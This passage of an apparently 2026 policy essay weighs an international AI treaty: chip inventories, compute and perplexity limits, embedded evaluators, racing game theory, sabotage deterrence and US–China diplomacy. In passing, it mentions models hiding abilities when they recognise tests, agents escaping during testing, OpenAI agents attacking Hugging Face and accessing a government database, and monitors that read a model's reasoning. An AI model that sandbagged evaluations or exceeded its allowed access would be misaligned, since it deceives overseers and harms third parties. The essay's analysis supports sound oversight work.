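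A framework convention, such as the one Singapore has suggested, leaves the limits for later, so states can agree to it before they know what to regulate. It also locks in very little. But it prevents no harm by itself, and is useful mainly because states could agree on limits faster once they knew which ones they needed. If it raised the chance of learning and acting in time from 50% to 70%, it would reduce the expected harm in the original example from 5 to 3. That is a substantial gain from a treaty with so few obligations, provided the states later adopt limits.

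Limits that depend on measured capabilities address more of the objection. Under such a treaty, stricter duties would begin when tests showed that a model could, for example, automate most AI research. *Architecture Without an Architect?* reports that Maas prefers rules about capabilities to bans on techniques, which often have harmless uses too. If the dangerous ability never appeared, the limit would never take effect, so an unneeded treaty would impose little burden. Such a limit is also the nearest practical equivalent of Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable cap.

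It is hard to measure reliably whether a model has reached one of these triggers. If a model recognises a test and hides an ability, the limit takes effect too late. Even when a model hides nothing, the results can be ambiguous, as METR and Anthropic found with the warning threshold for automated research, and two rival governments would find it even harder to agree on what they mean. The United States is already developing a capability threshold for frontier models under an executive order of June 2026, but the Internet Governance Project notes that the tests behind it will be classified. Other countries could not use a secret threshold to judge whether a treaty's limits applied.

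A trigger would work better if the treaty said what happens while the parties disagree. For example, they could pause the disputed model for a fixed period, which would make a false alarm more disruptive but a missed danger less likely. Even an unreliable trigger can be worthwhile. If it prevented only half the expected harm but reduced the burden of an unneeded treaty from 3 to 1, waiting would be better only if the chance of learning in time were above 82%, compared with 46% for the half-effective fixed rule.

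An expiry date most directly addresses lock-in, since a state that benefits from an outdated rule cannot keep it alive by blocking amendments. It also limits how long governments hold any new surveillance powers. But it does not improve a badly aimed rule in the meantime, and any state whose consent is needed for renewal can end a good rule by refusing. Five years may also be too short to learn much by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, five quiet years reduce the probability of disaster only from 20% to 16%. A treaty with a five-year term would need to fund safety research and require companies to share evidence, or the parties would face the same decision again knowing little more.

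None of these devices fully resolves the worry about concentrated power, and flexible limits could make it worse. Parson favours early controls that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn. He accepts that technical experts would need more authority to do this, which would take some decisions away from elected bodies. Legislatures could keep more control by voting on every change, but the votes would take time and again make the treaty hard to correct.

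## Could compliance be checked?

Governments could check much of what an AI treaty might require, but mostly by sending inspectors, who already know how to count equipment and visit buildings. Inspectors need a company's records or monitoring devices to learn what its chips are computing, and those devices are still largely at the research stage. Research is the hardest to check because a new idea may leave nothing for an inspector to see.

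Scher and Thiergart found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that many of the ideal verification tools are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections can often replace them. Scher later co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, which relies on such inspections. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification, each meant to cover weak points in the others. Some are features of the chips, some are separate devices, and some depend on people, such as whistleblowers. But Baker and colleagues also found that researchers had not yet examined many of the practical questions in detail, which makes it hard to judge what is feasible.

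### Counting chips

A few companies design and manufacture nearly all advanced AI chips, so an inventory could start from their sales records. It would have to cover many more owners than the best-known AI companies. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 16 million Nvidia H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of these. Manufacturers had sold about 4 million more that were not yet running.

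The inventory would also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If that continued, about half of all the AI computing power ever sold would be less than nine months old. This growth would help any scheme that relied on new chip features. If every chip sold from now on could report its location, chips without the feature would make up only a sixteenth of the world's AI computing power after three years. But millions of those older chips would remain, which matters a lot for a treaty that covers small clusters.

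A government can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the sender. Nvidia built optional location software in 2025, so this method is close to ready. It shows which country a chip is in but not what the chip is doing.

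### Looking inside data centres

Satellites can find the largest sites. A million H100s draw about 1.4 gigawatts, including cooling, which is more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. A single training run can need far fewer chips. At 40% of their rated speed, which is realistic for large runs, about 29,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. They draw about 40 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do. Satellite images and electricity records can therefore show inspectors where to go, but the inspectors still have to enter the building, count the chips and compare the serial numbers with the sales records.

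Compliance is easiest to check when a treaty covers only very large sites. MIRI's draft treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. That many H100s use less electricity than a supermarket, so checking the rule would depend almost entirely on sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues studied rules on large-scale development, so their six layers of verification do not show that governments could enforce such a low threshold.

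### Following a training run

A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next, so inspectors also need to know how the chips are used. The simplest method is to check that the company's records account for every chip-hour. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month.

Larsen and Dean have worked out a system for checking compliance with their proposed cap on capability research. A company logs who ran each job, on which chips, when, and with what code and data. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that could improve capabilities and those that could not. Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor checks the report.

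Random sampling catches large errors quickly. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless computing power goes to capability research, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including some of it. If the share is 2%, the chance is only 45% for one report but approaches certainty over a year of reports. These figures assume that the auditor can recognise capability research, and Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of it.

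They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough for a rule about how a company divides its computing power, but not for a ceiling on individual training runs. In a month, 6% of 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the threshold for MIRI's ban.

Researchers have proposed more precise methods. During a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, so a device on the network cables might recognise the run without reading the data. Alternatively, the company could save copies of the model during training, and inspectors could repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training on a computer they trust. If they got the same result, the log for that stretch would probably be accurate. Both methods need much more testing before rival governments could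 rely on them.

### Why compute limits weaken

Inspectors can check a limit on training compute before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The limit's weakness is that better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Epoch AI measures this by combining models' capability scores with data on their training compute, then estimating how much of the improvement came from better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) uses this approach to estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Scher and colleagues assume.

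If a result takes C operations today and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, it will take C ÷ g^t operations after t years. The table uses C = 10^26.

| Years from now | Operations needed with a threefold yearly gain | Operations needed with a sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

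At the sixfold rate, the work done by 29,000 chips in the earlier example would need only about 800 after two years. After 2.6 years, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today without exceeding MIRI's limit of 10^24. To prevent this, governments would have to cut the limit by five sixths every year. Algorithmic progress would probably slow under a strict treaty, because finding better algorithms takes large experiments that the treaty would restrict.

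Some compute thresholds are already out of date. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of them would fall outside the definition. In March 2025, Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

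Kaplan also revealed that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders could not tell whether these models were above or below a common legal threshold, even though Anthropic was not trying to break a treaty. A government that wants to enforce a compute limit will need access to companies' records.

A forum user calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Plan A, for example, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. Another user replied that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 operations, and that the important figure is how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Nobody outside the companies knows that figure. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most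 important resource" for AI research, so limits on how much compute a company has, or on how it uses that compute, should remain effective longer than a limit on each run.

### Testing what a model can do

Tests of dangerous capabilities avoid this problem because they measure the capabilities directly, regardless of the resources used to produce them. They can also compare models from different countries. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the hacking skills that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier.

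UK AISI found that test results are less reliable when models recognise the tests. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if it has better software for using tools and carrying out tasks. She added that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes results hard to compare, and that they may need a model's weights to reproduce a test. A treaty would therefore have to specify the test, the software used with the model and the testers' level of access.

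Testing may also come too late. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is still using a new model only internally.

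### Perplexity as a speed limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (November 2026), proposes that companies agree on limits based on perplexity, which developers can track while training a model, and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

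Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss, L, is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the figures use natural logarithms.

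Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit doesn't weaken when someone finds a better way to pretrain models, because it applies to the result. Measuring perplexity also shows changes in the pace of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. A year's progress at the old rate now takes about seven weeks.

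Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit for three reasons. It misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. OpenAI's figures support the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have captured very little of the progress in those years.

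Comparing losses across companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.69, and the second looks much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this particular problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

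Even a fair comparison can mislead, because perplexity depends on how well-judged a model's confidence is as well as on its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate model does not always have the better perplexity. For example, suppose each question has only two possible answers. A model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time but always 98% confident looks weaker, with a loss of 0.60, because its rare mistakes add so much to the loss.

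Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing if competent auditors can read the training code and data. But they find it plausible that companies could build a superhuman AI researcher just by giving existing models more post-training. Unused improvements in pretraining would also accumulate under the limit, as they would during a pause.

| Measure | When can inspectors check it? | Does a fixed limit weaken as algorithms improve? | Does it count gains made after pretraining? |
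|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | During training | Yes | Only the operations used, not the ability gained |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Not when pretraining improves | No |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Once a usable model exists | No | Yes, if the model shows its full ability |

The measures have different weaknesses, so a treaty could sensibly combine them. For example, it could use computing power to decide which companies to inspect and capability tests to decide what those companies may do next.

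### Evaluators with a desk in the building

All these methods work better if someone independent can see a company's records. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, and Amodei calls them the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators in September 2026. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR had started and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

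Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides which passages fall into them. The redactions in METR's November study show how much this arrangement can keep from outsiders.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working there for four months. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive,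 Sam Altman, promised in September.

The bank supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent have a legal right to see banks' books and can order changes, but METR has neither power. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

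Legal powers are not enough if nobody uses them firmly. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators try to confirm or disprove. A treaty could use the same approach, since "no model has run outside the monitored system this month" is much easier to check than "our models are safe".

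### Inspection without giving away secrets

A company can choose evaluators it trusts, but a treaty might require it to admit people chosen by a rival government. Arms control offers several ways to limit what these inspectors learn. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked large vehicles as they left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspectors could verify that no banned missiles came out, but they did not learn how the factories worked. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

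Engineers have also built prototype "information barriers", which measure a warhead's radiation and report only whether it matches its owner's declaration. An AI equivalent might read a company's training records inside a sealed machine and report only whether the run stayed below the limit. The company would have to trust that the machine didn't leak secrets, and the inspectors would have to trust that the company hadn't altered it. Building it jointly from simple parts would help, but no arms treaty has yet relied on an information barrier.

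The problem is harder for AI than for nuclear warheads in one respect, because an inspector can take the model itself by copying its weights. Inspectors from rival states should therefore see as little as possible of what happens inside the computers. They could still count chips, monitor power use and watch what enters and leaves a building. Capability tests and code reviews require more access, so states might leave these to national evaluators and exchange only the results.

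### Why research is the hardest to check

Research on better algorithms needs no special factory, and its result can be a page of mathematics. Inspectors would also have to distinguish this research from permitted work. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This definition avoids some arguments about a researcher's motives but includes a lot of useful safety work.

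The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans work that closely resembles legitimate science, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining, and Western governments learned how large it was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Negotiators later drafted an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001 because American officials thought it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets. Whistleblowers matter most when banned work is this hard to tell apart from legitimate research. A treaty that protected and rewarded them could probably do better than waiting for a defector, though it couldn't guarantee that one would come forward.

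AI research is easier to observe than this comparison suggests, partly because most ideas about algorithms need testing on a lot of chips. Inspectors who monitor large experiments can therefore see some of the research, even if they can't see the thinking behind it. Research may also become more visible as AI does more of it, because an AI agent's work happens in a data centre and can leave a complete log, unlike a person's private thinking. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that outsiders track how much of its research AI carries out, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

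A research ban that inspectors could only partly check might still be useful, because it would slow the efficiency gains that weaken compute limits. If it cut the yearly gain from sixfold to twofold, a developer would need 6.6 years instead of 2.6 to match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP while staying within MIRI's limit. But governments could not safely count on that extra time, since a secret discovery would weaken the limit without their knowing.

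## Will competing states accept binding rules?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had accepted a binding international limit on developing AI. About twenty other governments want stronger rules, but nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. Game theory offers a simple explanation for both countries' reluctance and suggests what might change it.

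### Why rivals race

Suppose two states can each restrain AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets 60 points. A state that races alone wins a decisive lead worth 100 points and leaves the other with 20. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which averages 60. Any race also carries a 10% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so each state's expected points fall by a tenth whenever either state races. State A's points come first in each cell.

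| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| A races | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. But whatever B does, A does better by racing. It gets a payoff of 90 instead of 60 if B holds back, and 54 instead of 18 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. A promise alone doesn't help, because each state gains by breaking it.

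Once the risk of disaster exceeds 40%, neither state gains by being the first to break a deal. At 50%, for example, racing alone is worth only 50 points. Each state still needs some trust in the other, because at that risk a state that restrains while its rival races gets 10 points, compared with 30 if it races too. A should therefore restrain only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. At an 80% risk, that threshold falls to one in six.

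Whether states accept binding rules depends on how much risk each government sees in AGI. If government A puts that risk at 2% and government B puts it at 50%, A will race whatever B does. B will expect this and race too, even though it is badly frightened.

Inspections can make up for a lower perceived risk. Suppose A secretly starts a project that breaks the treaty. If B discovers the project before it succeeds, B starts racing too, and both get the outcome of a mutual race. The table shows how likely discovery must be to make cheating not worthwhile. It also shows how quickly inspectors would have to find such a project on average, assuming the chance of discovery is the same each month and the project runs until they find it.

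| Perceived risk of disaster | Chance of discovery needed | Average time to find a two-year project | Average time to find a one-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% | 7 months | 3 months |
| 10% | 83% | 13 months | 7 months |
| 20% | 63% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 30% | 36% | 54 months | 27 months |
| 40% | None | No inspectors needed | No inspectors needed |

If AI speeds up AI research, a secret project will take less time, so inspectors will have to detect it sooner. Penalties lower the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating. If sanctions took 20 points from a state caught cheating, the chance needed at a 10% risk would fall from 83% to 54%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume an even race after discovery, and a state that discovers cheating late may be too far behind for that.

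States also have less reason to cheat when the prize is smaller. If racing alone won 65 points instead of 100, cheating would not be worthwhile at a 10% risk, even without inspectors. In September, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such a ban would hardly affect who leads in AI, so states would have less reason to break it, although the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that some might anyway.

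### How racing erodes safety

The example above takes the risk of disaster as given. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition itself raises that risk. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

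A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e ÷ μ. But it had a 1 ÷ n chance of winning anyway, and would now win with a less safe system, which loses it ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal, at s = μ ÷ (en). The risk of disaster is then

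1 − μ ÷ (en),

or zero if μ is at least en. The model gives different formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. The table applies all three with μ = 1, which means that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the gap between the least and most capable team possible.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all of them |
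|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between rivals makes every case safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. A US–China dialogue might therefore improve safety before it produces any rules.

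In one model of an AI race, making every team's capability public increases the danger, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Publishing comparisons of American and Chinese AI systems could have the same effect if no agreement limits the race. This result doesn't count against inspections, which would show each state whether the other was keeping an agreement. The teams in the model know about each other's capability but cannot make agreements.

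Armstrong and colleagues do not model enmity levels above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Governments have sometimes talked as if they had this preference.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that the attitude behind the American Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

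They doubt a moratorium would work, because armed forces want the dangerous abilities it would forbid, such as hacking. They write that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. They also expect states to abandon any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can rely on deterrence instead of binding rules. A state that sees a rival close to dominating the world through AI, or to losing control of it, has strong reason to disable the rival's project. It could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training, then openly attack the power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre. If every state expects this, none will try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already exists,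 so states only need to recognise it. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection, since construction would take three to five times as long and hackers and insiders could still get in.

In the payoff table, a threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. If a state whose project is sabotaged ends up with 50 points, and the risk of disaster is 10%, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once the sabotage has a 75% chance of working.

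*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states should not race to build human-level AI. It treats deterrence as a promising strategy alongside cooperation, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance looks imminent. But it predicts that deterrence would slow AI rather than stop it permanently, and warns that threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

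Deterrence also needs much of what a treaty needs. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make clear which actions would provoke which response, to agree not to fortify data centres, and to allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. They model the agreement on data centres on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which was binding. Without some agreed line, a government would have to guess which training run might get its data centres bombed. Sabotage is therefore more convincing as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one.

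### What governments and companies have signed

| Text | Who accepted it at the start | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | The European Union | Binding on companies that supply the EU market |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024 | Signatories including the EU, the UK and the United States | Binding on states that ratify, once five have done so |
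| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | Political commitment |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Six US companies | None |
| Paris declaration, 9 November 2026 | Six states and ten companies | None |

Of these, only the EU AI Act puts binding duties directly on frontier developers. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, wherever the developers are based. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover from August 2026. However, the Act excludes military uses and most research before a model reaches the market. Models can cause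 harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote its AI convention to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets no limit on AI's capabilities and exempts national security. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. China did not take part in the negotiations. The United States signed under President Biden, but President Trump's views make ratification unlikely.

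The Call for Control is cautious about international law. The text published by the President of Finland asks for mandatory testing before deployment, but it only asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution". The institution could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. The signatories include Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Singapore, as well as much of Europe.

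Stanciuc noted the absence of Britain, France, Japan and India, as well as the United States and China. Some of these states may still support rules. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, and France organised a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the Call appeared.

The White House accord relies on companies to police themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Amodei called it only a start. The accord mentions possible future laws but has no penalty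 for a company that ignores it.

The Paris declaration, as given in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has little effect in a country whose authorities set no strict standards.

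Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed in Paris. All except France had also signed the Call for Control, but 15 of the Call's 20 countries were not among the first signatories in Paris. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese company were absent. Both texts remain open to new signatories, but some of the governments that called for stronger controls have so far not accepted the more detailed promises made in Paris.

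### Washington's refusal

The Trump administration opposed international oversight both before and after the summer's attacks. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI. In June 2026, a State Department official offered partnerships between free-market economies instead of a global framework (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

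At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump called proposals for international oversight a "globalist scheme" and compared people who fear AI to those who warn about global warming (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He had already called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" on social media. Given the numbers in the payoff table, a leader who believes the threat is a hoax would race unless discovery was almost certain.

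The Security Council met on 23 September to discuss safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. It was the first meeting with that focus, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia's prime minister disclosed the same day that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. In that year's General Assembly debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five statements four years earlier.

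The Council's permanent members disagreed about what to do. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, summarises their positions. France wanted AI's capabilities to grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and urged states to write common rules through the UN. Britain called for safe AI, more openness from companies and better protection against accidents. Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

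The meeting was a briefing, so the members did not have to vote. A binding Security Council resolution on AI would need all five permanent members to support it or abstain, and at least two of them opposed international control in principle.

### What Beijing supports

China's official position is much more supportive of global rules. At the same meeting, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for the early creation of a global framework with broad support and with the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Fu also asked states to avoid an arms race in military AI and to ensure that humans always make the final decision. He promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, and invited more countries to join.

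China has also been developing its own guidance, and on 14 September it released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks and recommended countermeasures. Zhang (2026) describes the framework in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, and recalls that China warned the Security Council in 2023 against letting AI become a "runaway horse".

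But Chinese officials consistently call for access to technology alongside safety. In September Fu opposed exclusive technological blocs and said every state had a right to choose its AI products. In November Fu told the Council that states should not stretch the idea of national security too far or put up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Neither speech named the United States, but both complaints fit US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

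None of this commits China to limiting its own AI or admitting foreign inspectors. It did not sign the Call for Control, and it risks little by supporting a global framework while Washington rejects the idea. So its speeches are weak evidence that it would accept a strict treaty. They do suggest that American negotiators could offer China the access to chips it wants in return for the access to Chinese data centres that the United States would need.

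### From Washington to Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping made their most concrete agreement on AI during Xi's visit to the United States in September. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet by November, and a channel to communicate about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports these commitments in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, based on a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two. According to the fact sheet, both countries agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's report calls it AI throughout.

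Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese company's agents escaped during a test, for example, officials in Beijing could decide that the incident was not serious enough to report, and they would not be breaking any published rule. The agreement is still a sensible start, because a state gives up much less by warning a rival about a runaway AI than by slowing its own research.

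Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails". Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a specific definition.

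The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that an officer switched the system on earlier that day.

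In November 2024, the Biden administration and China both announced that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, which makes it more ambitious but also much harder to define.

### Would a treaty help those who stay outside it?

Critics object that a treaty would give the lead to any country that refused to join. The objection hardly applies to a treaty among the countries that signed the Call for Control, because they do not have the lead. Such a treaty would be safe to sign but would do little to slow frontier AI development. The objection is much stronger against a treaty that binds only the United States or only China, since the other could catch up or pull further ahead.

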